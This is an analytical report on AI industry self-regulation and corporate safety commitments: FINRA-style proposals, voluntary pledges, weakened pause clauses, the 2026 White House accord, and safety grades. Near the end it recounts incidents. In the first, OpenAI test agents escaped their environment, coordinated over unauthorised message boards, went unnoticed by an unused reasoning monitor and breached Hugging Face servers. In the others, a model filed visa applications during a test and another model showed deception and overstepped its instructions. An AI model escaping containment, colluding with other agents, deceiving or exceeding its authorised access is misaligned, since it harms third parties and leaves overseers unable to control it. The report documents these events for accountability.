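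FINRA writes detailed rules on matters such as record-keeping and the treatment of customers. Minor rule changes take effect at once, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. Major ones first need public comment and the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. FINRA examines its members, fines them, and can permanently ban a firm or a person from the business. Those it disciplines can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry.

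Self-regulation in the securities industry has a mixed record. In 1994 two economists found that dealers in many of the busiest Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide at customers' expense. FINRA's predecessor was responsible for policing those dealers, and the SEC afterwards required it to put more public members on its board. Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, owned a member firm for decades. The SEC also missed his fraud, so it was as much a failure of government inspection as of self-regulation.

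*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), by Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, gives a broader measure based on FINRA's public records. About 7% of financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and about a third of those were repeat offenders. Roughly half lost their jobs after an offence, but many of these soon found work at another firm. The industry is far from clean, but the economists could count the offenders only because FINRA makes firms report them, and there is no evidence that advisers would behave better without FINRA.

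FINRA, which regulates US stockbrokers, deals with familiar offences. Its examiners can compare a customer's instructions with the trades a broker made to see whether the broker cheated. AI evaluators have no agreed test for whether a model would deceive its operators. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy also point out in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that no FINRA examination has ever produced a national security secret. A body with early access to every leading model would produce them regularly, and foreign spies would want to infiltrate it.

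### The Frontier Model Forum and Hassabis's proposal

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023, five days after making voluntary promises at the White House, according to GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*. Its members share safety practices and have helped pay for outside research. Every major frontier company except Elon Musk's xAI had joined by April 2026, when Thomas wrote that the Forum still lacked compulsory membership, legal authority and government oversight. It is structured much more like Responsible Care than FINRA, but nobody has data to show whether its results have been similar.

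In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July 2026), Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body modelled on FINRA. It would operate under federal oversight, and its board would include independent experts and open-source representatives. Companies would probably provide most of its funding, because it would need expensive staff and a lot of computing power.

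The body would classify a model as a frontier model if it scored above a set threshold on benchmarks that the body kept up to date. At first, companies would voluntarily submit these models up to 30 days before release. The body would work with government agencies and national laboratories to test them for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. It would start with tests developed in consultation with the companies, then write its own secret tests so that companies could not train their models to pass them. Once the process had been shown to work, all frontier models, including foreign and open ones, would have to pass before release in the United States. Models below the threshold would be exempt.

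Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) highlighted Hassabis's suggestion that the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the danger became serious enough. Each company would then lose much less by slowing down than if it did so alone.

The idea quickly found support in government. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, developed with help from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, for a regulator that would report to the SEC. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) also listed Senator Dave McCormick among the supporters and described the model as a middle option between leaving the market alone and direct control.

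### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The companies are now planning something weaker. On 15 September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the talks had begun before Anthropic's chief executive publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised Trump against the idea, according to Gold's *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (2026).

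By late September the three companies were setting up their safety group without government oversight and hoped to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The companies had wanted federal oversight, Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

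The Authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies had not said how it would enforce these rules. They would presumably fund it too, since the government has no part in it. The table compares these plans with the older bodies.

| Body | Can a firm stay out? | Who checks | Strongest sanction | Government's part |
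|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, before certification | Yes | Each member checks itself | Expulsion, never used | None |
| INPO | Every American nuclear operator belongs | Visiting teams, partly from other plants | A bad grade, dearer insurance, pressure on executives | A separate regulator can close plants |
| FINRA | No | FINRA's examiners | A permanent ban from the business | The SEC approves rules and hears appeals |
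| Frontier Model Forum | Yes | No outside regulator | Loss of membership | None |
| Hassabis's proposal | At first | The new body, with federal agencies | Eventually, no release in the United States | Federal oversight |
| Standards Authority, as planned in September 2026 | Yes | Auditors it certifies | Not settled | None |

The Authority plans to certify outside auditors, which would put it ahead of early Responsible Care. It would also publish, or at least agree on, a common standard, making it easier to see which companies were doing less than the others. But a company that disliked a finding could leave, as the dirty chemical firm could, and lose only the benefits of membership. The companies also have no equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to back up self-regulation. So most of the conditions under which self-regulation has worked elsewhere are missing, although an accident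 at one company would damage the others too.

Antitrust law also poses a problem for a voluntary body. FINRA avoids it because Congress wrote its role into statute. Thomas suggests that the president could use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilisation, to sponsor a voluntary agreement that is exempt from antitrust liability. The government could then buy AI only from companies that met the agreed standards. This would give companies a financial reason to join without waiting for Congress, though the incentive would be weak for a company that sells mainly to the public.

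### Protection for incumbents

Critics of these bodies worry that the leading companies would use them to keep out competitors. Rules that cost $20 million a year to follow would be a minor expense for Google but could bankrupt a start-up. A body's founders would also decide who counts as a frontier developer, and could write tests that suit the way they already build models. Safety rules against releasing a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) would especially benefit companies that sell access to closed models, whether or not the rules were justified.

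Thomas replies that this danger is greater for small stockbrokers than for frontier AI. Training a leading model already costs billions of dollars, so compliance costs would hardly determine who can compete. A supervising agency could reject a rule that served only incumbents, and public comment would let newcomers object beforehand. Hassabis's exemption for weaker models also protects most start-ups and universities.

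The point about cost is persuasive for companies that train the largest models, but weaker for firms that reach the threshold cheaply, which are the competitors incumbents have most reason to fear. Thomas wants the government rather than the industry to set the threshold, because incumbents would set it to their own advantage. The rest of his reply depends on supervision and public comment. The Standards Authority that the three companies planned in September has no supervisor, so the objection is much stronger against it than against a real FINRA for AI.

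Meta's reported opposition fits this worry, but Meta also has an ordinary interest in avoiding rules. A careless company restricted by such a body would make the same complaint as a company that was merely an unwelcome rival.

### What a stronger body would need

A supervised body could still fail if the companies that pay for it also control it. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare this danger to the position of credit-rating agencies, which are paid by the firms whose debt they rate. The agencies' reputation suffered badly in the 2008 financial crisis. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy also warn that public members on a board can gradually adopt the industry's view.

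Nguyen and colleagues would let companies pay for shared testing equipment but not for writing standards, and would have public-interest institutions do the testing. They would also tie long-term funding to guaranteed access, including to models a company uses only internally, so that the company could not quietly withdraw the money or the access. Thomas would raise the money through a levy on computing providers, who would pass the cost on to everyone who uses computing power, so no single developer would have much financial leverage. The levy seems more practical, because non-industry donors would struggle to pay AI specialists, for whom Thomas assumes about $1 million a year each.

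Enforcement is harder, and Thomas calls it the least developed part of the proposals. He would have the body's staff audit companies throughout a model's life and impose lighter penalties, such as extra tests. The government would keep the power to suspend a model or impose a large fine, and it would write its own rule if the body failed to write an adequate one by a deadline. The Cato Institute sketched a similar division, in which accredited evaluators test models and a federal agency makes the final decision on whether a company may release them.

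Such a body would have only about a dozen members, according to Thomas, compared with FINRA's 3,000. This would make each member easier to watch and a fraud like Madoff's harder to hide. But each member would also be rich, politically powerful and difficult to expel. FINRA can ban a small broker without anyone outside the industry noticing, but a ban on Google's or OpenAI's main model would disrupt millions of customers and provoke a political fight in Washington.

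Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* presents the supporters' best argument, which is that a body with industry money could hire testers at market pay and update its benchmarks faster than a government department. The Boeing case supports part of this, because the FAA had too few experts of its own. It also shows the argument's limit, because the supervising agency needs enough of the same experts to know when the industry's testers have missed a problem or failed to report it.

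Even good testers cannot certify a property that nobody knows how to measure. Nguyen and her co-authors recommend certifying a company's testing and monitoring procedures rather than a single model on a single day, because models change so quickly. That is sensible while the science is immature, but like the chemical industry's audits, it would check procedures, and a company could follow them carefully and still release a dangerous model.

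## Whether AI companies have kept their safety promises

Because there is no supervised industry body, the public has mostly had to rely on AI companies' promises about their own conduct. Most of these promises are voluntary, and breaking them carries no legal penalty of its own.

Whether a company kept a promise is only part of what matters. Suppose a company promises to spend a tenth of its research budget on safety. The promise is unclear unless the company defines safety research, and if it doesn't publish its accounts, outsiders can't tell whether it spent the money. If it had planned to spend a tenth anyway, keeping the promise changed nothing. But if it had planned to spend 2% and ends up spending 7%, it has broken its promise and still done more safety research than it otherwise would have.

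Four separate questions apply to any promise: was it specific, did the company keep it, can outsiders tell whether the company kept it, and did it change the company's behaviour?

### The 2023 White House commitments

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies promised to attack their own models in search of dangerous abilities (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect unreleased models from theft, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to help people recognise AI-generated content, publish what their models can and can't do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer. The commitments were to last until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

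*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, which split up the eight commitments using their own words. A company got a point if documents it had released by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses didn't count, so each company had some control over its score.

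The companies scored 53% on average, or about 16 of the 30 points. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, with at least 60% each.

Companies did worst on securing model weights. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

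A zero does not prove that a company broke its promise, because the study scores companies on what they disclose. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company with excellent security that it never describes gets the same zero as a company with no security. Secrecy is also easier to justify for security than in other areas, since a detailed account of a company's defences could help a thief. Some signatories mostly don't build models, so they had few weights to protect.

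Another difficulty was that the July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than any that companies had released by then, so a signatory that never built one had arguably promised nothing about the models it did have. The September version instead covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best model.

Some promises are also hard to interpret. It is easy to check whether a company pays people for reporting flaws, but much harder to say whether it has kept its promise of "empowering" its trust and safety team.

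The study also can't show whether the commitments changed anything, because it doesn't compare companies' conduct with what they would have done anyway. Early signatories scored better than later ones, perhaps because they took the promise more seriously, but they are also mostly large AI developers that already published a lot about their models. The White House had set up no monitoring. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies report after six months on what they had done to meet each commitment, and whether they had changed their behaviour to do it.

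### OpenAI's promise of computing power

OpenAI made a more specific promise in the same month. It set up a team, led by the alignment researchers Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. It pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this problem over the next four years.

That promise was smaller than it sounded. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power, then on one reading it had pledged 20 units over four years, or five a year. If the company was using 1,000 units a year by 2025, those five would be 0.5% of its computing power, though a casual reader would have expected 20%.

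Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded their team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to the promised 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. A few months later, Sam Altman said OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company.

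According to Fortune, OpenAI was not keeping its 2023 promise, although the four-year period does not end until July 2027. Altman's version of the promise would be easier to keep because much ordinary product work could count as a safety effort. Although the pledge included a precise number, outsiders could check whether OpenAI had kept Altman's version only if the company published both how it divides its computing power and what it counts as safety.

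### The 2024 Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a promise that was far easier to check. They agreed to publish safety protocols (Longterm Wiki, *16 companies committed to publish frontier AI safety protocols*) by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

Anthropic and OpenAI had already published safety frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind published its first a few days before the Seoul summit, so the promise can't be why those three published frameworks. But Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the days before the Paris summit, which suggests the deadline had some effect. Elon Musk's xAI published only a draft in time, and then missed its own three-month deadline for a final version.

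Two signatories, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai (called Zhipu when it signed), still had no published framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). They were then sixteen months late. This is probably the clearest broken promise, and anyone could see it because the companies had promised a public document by a set date. DeepSeek and Alibaba had no framework either, but neither had signed in Seoul.

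In the Seoul text, companies also made a stronger promise to set thresholds for severe risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below them. Each company would choose its own thresholds, so an outsider would have trouble showing that a company had crossed them. Several companies have since loosened the parts of their frameworks that put this promise into practice.

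### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a set of "if-then" rules. A typical one works like this for biological weapons:

1. The company describes a danger, such as a person with a basic science degree using the model to make a deadly virus.
2. It sets a threshold, for example that the model would give such a person substantial help.
3. It tests the model, ideally with the safeguards switched off and with good tools, so that the test shows what a determined user might get out of it.
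4. If the model has reached the threshold, or the company can't rule this out, the company adds safeguards. These might be filters that block dangerous answers and stronger protection for the weights.
5. If the safeguards aren't ready, the company delays the release or stops developing the model.

The last step is the pause commitment. The fourth step has had some practical effect. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for biological weapons.

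A lot depends on the word "substantial" in the second step. Two honest scientists could disagree about whether the same test results show substantial help, and a company eager to release the model could side with the less concerned one. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that companies rarely use numerical thresholds. Numbers would make the promise more specific, but they would be somewhat arbitrary, since nobody knows what score on a biology test corresponds to a real danger.

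It also matters who makes the decision. The same reviewers complained that OpenAI's leaders can override its internal Safety Advisory Group, that it was unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement, and that Meta's framework gave its board no power over releases. xAI had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision, so its framework was specific about testing but committed the company to almost nothing afterward.

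### How the pause commitments changed

All four of the largest developers with frameworks have weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own, according to the index.

| Company | Earlier promise | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023: pause training or delay release if it couldn't meet its own safety requirements for more capable models | February 2026 (version 3): consider a pause, depending partly on competitors |
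| OpenAI | December 2023: release only models with "medium" risk or less after safeguards, and develop further only those with "high" risk or less | April 2025: may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024: put development or release on hold, or take further precautions, if a model neared a danger level before protections were ready | February 2025: its use of the protections may depend on whether other companies use similar ones |
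| Meta | February 2025: stop developing a model with "critical" risk that it couldn't reduce | By June 2026: a reviewer for the index judged that it had backslid |

Anthropic's change was the most prominent, because its Responsible Scaling Policy had been the model for other companies' frameworks. One reviewer wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". But Anthropic's promise had always been conditional. The 2023 version let the company loosen its rules in an emergency caused by a reckless actor, such as a rogue state. A 2024 revision broadened the exception, so that Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, though it would have to acknowledge the risk publicly and press the US government to act.

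Version 3 made the dependence on competitors part of the main policy. Anthropic would delay development if its leaders thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Two companies of about equal strength could each believe the other was ahead, and then neither would have to stop. Version 3 reduced what Anthropic promised to do about the danger on its own, but it added regular public reports on the risks of its models, with outside review of some of them. Reviewers still judged the policy the most detailed in the industry.

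OpenAI's clause has more conditions. Before relaxing a requirement, the company must confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully add to the overall danger. It must also stay more careful than the rival it is responding to. The April 2025 framework kept a rule that OpenAI must stop developing a model at the "critical" level until it has worked out adequate safeguards.

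The requirement to announce an adjustment is valuable because outsiders would at least learn that OpenAI had used the clause. Google DeepMind's wording doesn't require an announcement. Its 2025 framework describes the protections as recommendations for the whole industry, so a company could fall short of them without breaking any promise. The framework also says the protections would only really work if all the relevant companies adopted them.

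Meta's original framework counted a model as a critical risk only if the model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. If a competitor's model already made the same attack possible, Meta's might not qualify, even if it was just as dangerous.

The companies have reversed other promises too. The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually dropped their bans on military uses of their AI between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

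### Whether the companies had good reasons

The companies mainly argue that a pause by one company achieves little if the others continue. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, told TIME in February 2026 that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models while competitors went ahead. A company that stopped might also lose customers, researchers and any influence over how its rivals behave.

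This argument is reasonable for a single company but works badly when every company uses it. Suppose a reckless company releases a model without safeguards and creates a 1% chance of a $200 billion accident. A second company does the same and raises the chance to 1.3%. It can truthfully say that it added only 0.3 percentage points, but that is still $600 million in expected damage. If four companies follow the first and each adds 0.3 points, the chance of an accident more than doubles, to 2.2%. Reviewers for the index worried about this sort of collective decline in safety standards, since the least careful company can end up setting the standard for the rest.

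A safety promise that depends on what rivals do can still be useful. A promise to pause if rivals also pause could help companies that would all rather be careful but are afraid to go first. A policy that says a company may relax its rules if rivals relax theirs mostly gives it an excuse to do so. For a conditional pause to work, the companies need to agree on what would trigger it and how to check that everyone had stopped.

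AI companies haven't kept their safety promises. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said they endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute pointed out that a pause would happen only if companies in several countries, including China, stopped together on terms they could verify. None of the three companies offered to stop first or said what would start or end a pause.

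Another defence is that the early promises were too rigid. Companies wrote them before anybody knew how to measure most of the dangers. A strict rule also gives staff a motive to conclude that a model is just below the threshold, because crossing it would stop the company's main project. Revising a promise openly is better than reporting a dishonest test result, and the public can compare the old and new versions.

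The companies always reserved the right to revise their frameworks, so revising one isn't the same as breaking it. But a commitment to pause is useful only when pausing would be expensive, which is also when a company has the most reason to revise it. A commitment that the company can revise at that point may still guide its staff and embarrass its leaders, but outsiders shouldn't rely on it to stop a dangerous release.

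California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, with fines if they don't. This makes the promises more reliable, but it also gives a company's lawyers a reason to weaken them. The index suggests that approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe prompted some of the fuller frameworks that companies published in 2026.

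### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute publishes its index twice a year to put reputational pressure on companies. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. Institute staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and from a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside reviewers then graded the companies against a fixed standard rather than against one another. Each reviewer graded the areas they knew about and decided how much each indicator should count.

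| Company | Overall | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

"Existential safety" means having a credible plan for AI systems that could match or exceed human abilities. The best grade for it in the tables is a D+. The full report, the two-page summary and the web page all say that no company exceeded a C-, which is true but misleading. The full report also gives OpenAI's overall grade as a C+ in one sentence and a C in the table. The C is correct, because OpenAI's score is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+.

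These grades don't measure whether companies kept their promises. A company that promised little and did all of it could still get an F. The grade for safety frameworks comes closest, but it mostly reflects how good the written rules are. Like the White House study, the index depends on what companies choose to publish. The institute says it can't verify their claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful.

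The institute is also an advocate. In 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and in October 2025 it organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. One of the index's 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed that statement, so a company that thinks a ban would be a mistake can lose credit for disagreeing with the institute. Another indicator is whether the company answered the institute's survey.

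Removing those two indicators would probably change little, because both belong to an area with ten indicators, where the leading companies got their best grades. The choice of reviewers may matter more. The institute says it picked them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, but some are also campaigners. Sneha Revanur, for example, runs Encode, a group that advocates AI regulation. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential. Another panel could have given Anthropic a B on the same evidence.

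The companies' ranking is more convincing than their grades. Wang and colleagues used a different method and also placed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the better performers.

Some of the reviewers' comments go further than the index's evidence. On the Future of Life Institute's web page, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says that companies are now planning to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The revised frameworks leave companies room to do this in some circumstances, which is worrying, but they don't show that any company plans to.

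The index reports that almost no company had a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. Some companies paid their outside testers. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished only after its own staff had been using the model widely for some time, so the tests could not have prevented harm during that period.

### The September 2026 accord

The newest promise deals with some of these gaps. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that President Trump and six companies signed a one-page document on 29 September 2026, which Trump published as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The White House also calls the document the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

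Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but didn't sign. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly suggested the accord to Trump at a state dinner and then drafted it (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*).

The accord has four parts. Each company will:

- put in place "robust internal controls" on what its models can do and how they behave, including controls to stop them hacking into other systems;
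- have people inside the company monitor those controls;
- bring in an independent outside auditor to assess whether the controls work;
- set up a committee of its board to review the internal and external auditors' reports.

Companies face no penalty if they take none of the steps in the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he had already seen "tremendous self-policing". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that the text leaves open the possibility that governments will later turn these steps into law.

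Supporters can point out that the near-term alternative to the accord was probably nothing. Trump opposed federal legislation, and Congress was deadlocked. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological progress had made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete, which is an argument for arrangements that can change quickly. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, which generally opposes regulation, called the accord "in many ways a positive step", though he thought it left questions unanswered (Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). Zuckerberg described it as a start.

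Dario Amodei of Anthropic also called it a start, but added that ways of dealing with the risks were still under discussion. Trump's adviser David Sacks sounded more satisfied, saying the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

Critics objected that the accord does not change companies' incentives. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the harm. Duball quotes him as saying that the race drives unsafe decisions "whose costs are borne by the American people". As is common with unenforced codes, a company that ignores the accord gets much the same credit for signing as one that follows it.

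The accord also repeats some of the 2023 mistakes. Wang and colleagues had recommended that promises be precise, suited to each company and open to public checking. The accord uses the imprecise word "robust", and Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, made the same promise about controlling models as OpenAI. The four parts do not include publishing the auditor's findings, so the public may never learn whether the controls worked.

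Some companies have to change more than others to meet the accord. OpenAI already had a safety committee with the power to stop a release, and Anthropic had already promised outside audits. Judging by the index, Google DeepMind had no formal audit in June, and xAI had no advisory, audit or oversight body at all. If xAI sets up a working board committee and hires a serious auditor, that would be decent evidence that the promise changed its behaviour.

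### What has happened since

After the accord, the government set up a task force, which Trump calls the Super Intelligence Force. Its first action was to tell companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their models, after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test. Gold (2026) described this in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies.

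*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force held its first official meeting on 15 October. This began a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. One working group will deal with the accord, and a senior defence official will build a system for companies to warn the government about breaches and other problems. The task force's leaders said they would not tolerate late warnings or a failure to take responsibility, but the meeting did not cover any new laws or rules.

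The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies and the task force agreed on the following dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, listed from a White House statement:

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
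| 31 December 2026 | Announce how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum in-house standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to convene an independent committee of its board to check compliance |

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft" to the accord. The meeting does make the promise more specific, because it sets a definite test of whether a company has an auditor on 31 December. The timetable for controls has to be announced, so outsiders will be able to check at least that commitment.

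The deadlines are still voluntary, and they cover the easy steps. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and a company could meet the first deadline by signing a contract with a friendly firm that gets little access to its models. Under the last item, companies commit only to "aim" to hold a meeting. A better test would be whether a board delays a model after an auditor reports that the company's controls don't work.

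## How AI companies acted when safety was costly

A board that delays a model after a bad audit gives up revenue, so the delay is better evidence of the company's motives than any agreement it has signed. Promises are easy to make, and careful and careless companies both make them, but a careless company is much less likely than a careful one to give up something valuable for safety when it doesn't have to.

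Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be careful or careless. If 95% of careful companies and 90% of careless ones say that safety comes first, hearing a company say it raises the chance that it is careful only to 51%. But suppose 60% of careful companies would hold back a profitable model that worried their safety staff, and only 10% of careless ones would. Seeing a company hold one back then raises the chance to 86%. (The figures are invented.)

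The 86% figure depends on careless companies having few other reasons to hold back. If publicity or a threatened lawsuit would lead 40% of them to hold back too, the figure falls to 60%. The possible benefits to a company of being cautious therefore matter as much as what it gave up.

We can't tell from a few well-known cases how often companies choose safety. Outsiders hear about restraint mainly when a company announces it, and about carelessness mainly when something goes wrong or an employee talks. If a company skips a test and nothing bad happens, outsiders will probably never know. The number of known accidents also depends on disclosure. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first reports under a new disclosure framework at OpenAI. A company that adopts such a framework will look worse than an equally accident-prone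 rival that doesn't.

### OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026). The models also got into accounts on two other services. OpenAI said the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

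OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. The table combines Sabin's account, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI could see | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and some forbidden internet access | The people who led the response in July did not know how significant this was |
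| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using a message board | On-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Heavy agent activity had knocked out an internal service | The security team repaired the service, and testing resumed |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe |
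| 19–21 July | Another alert led OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible | It began stopping the tests, told Hugging Face and announced its role |

The missed signals in May and June look more like poor communication than a decision to take a known risk. Stopping a test because of odd behaviour would have caused a delay of a few days, and the staff on call apparently did not realise what they were looking at. OpenAI has accepted that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

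OpenAI's response to an earlier warning is harder to excuse. Months before the attack, two employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The New York Times reported this in an article that Business Standard reprinted as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The Times had seen messages in which the employees set out their concerns, but the claim that no new precautions followed comes from the employees.

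OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes all safety concerns seriously and has internal channels for raising them, according to a Chinese account of the same report, 杨's *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026). He also acknowledged that the company needed to improve faster. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist quoted there, thought OpenAI's security was about what you would expect from a lab that had grown very fast and cared more about beating competitors than protecting its infrastructure.

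Acting on the warning would probably have taken fairly little effort. OpenAI already had a system that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and used it on many training runs, but did not run it on these tests. The company later estimated that its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favourable, since OpenAI had improved the system after studying this incident. Switching off some of the other safeguards made sense because the tests were meant to find out what the models could do without them, but that did not justify leaving the models unmonitored.

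OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate, which led to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had been in contact with one another, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

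METR's investigation is good evidence of what the agents did, but not of what OpenAI's managers knew. It dealt almost entirely with the week from 7 to 13 July, and its terms excluded OpenAI's internal investigation and planned fixes. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report, though METR said that any removals important to the conclusions were noted in it. The evidence about ignored warnings therefore comes from OpenAI and the newspaper's sources.

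### What OpenAI gave up afterwards

After the attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, on the latest models it meant to release. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* reported that this lasted two weeks and called it narrower than the word "pause" implies. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. The company said the work had come "at significant cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (Kahn, 2026) noted that Anthropic also temporarily paused some of its training.

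In late September OpenAI went further and cancelled the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). This is the best evidence in OpenAI's favour, because the company gave up a flagship product shortly before launch and said why.

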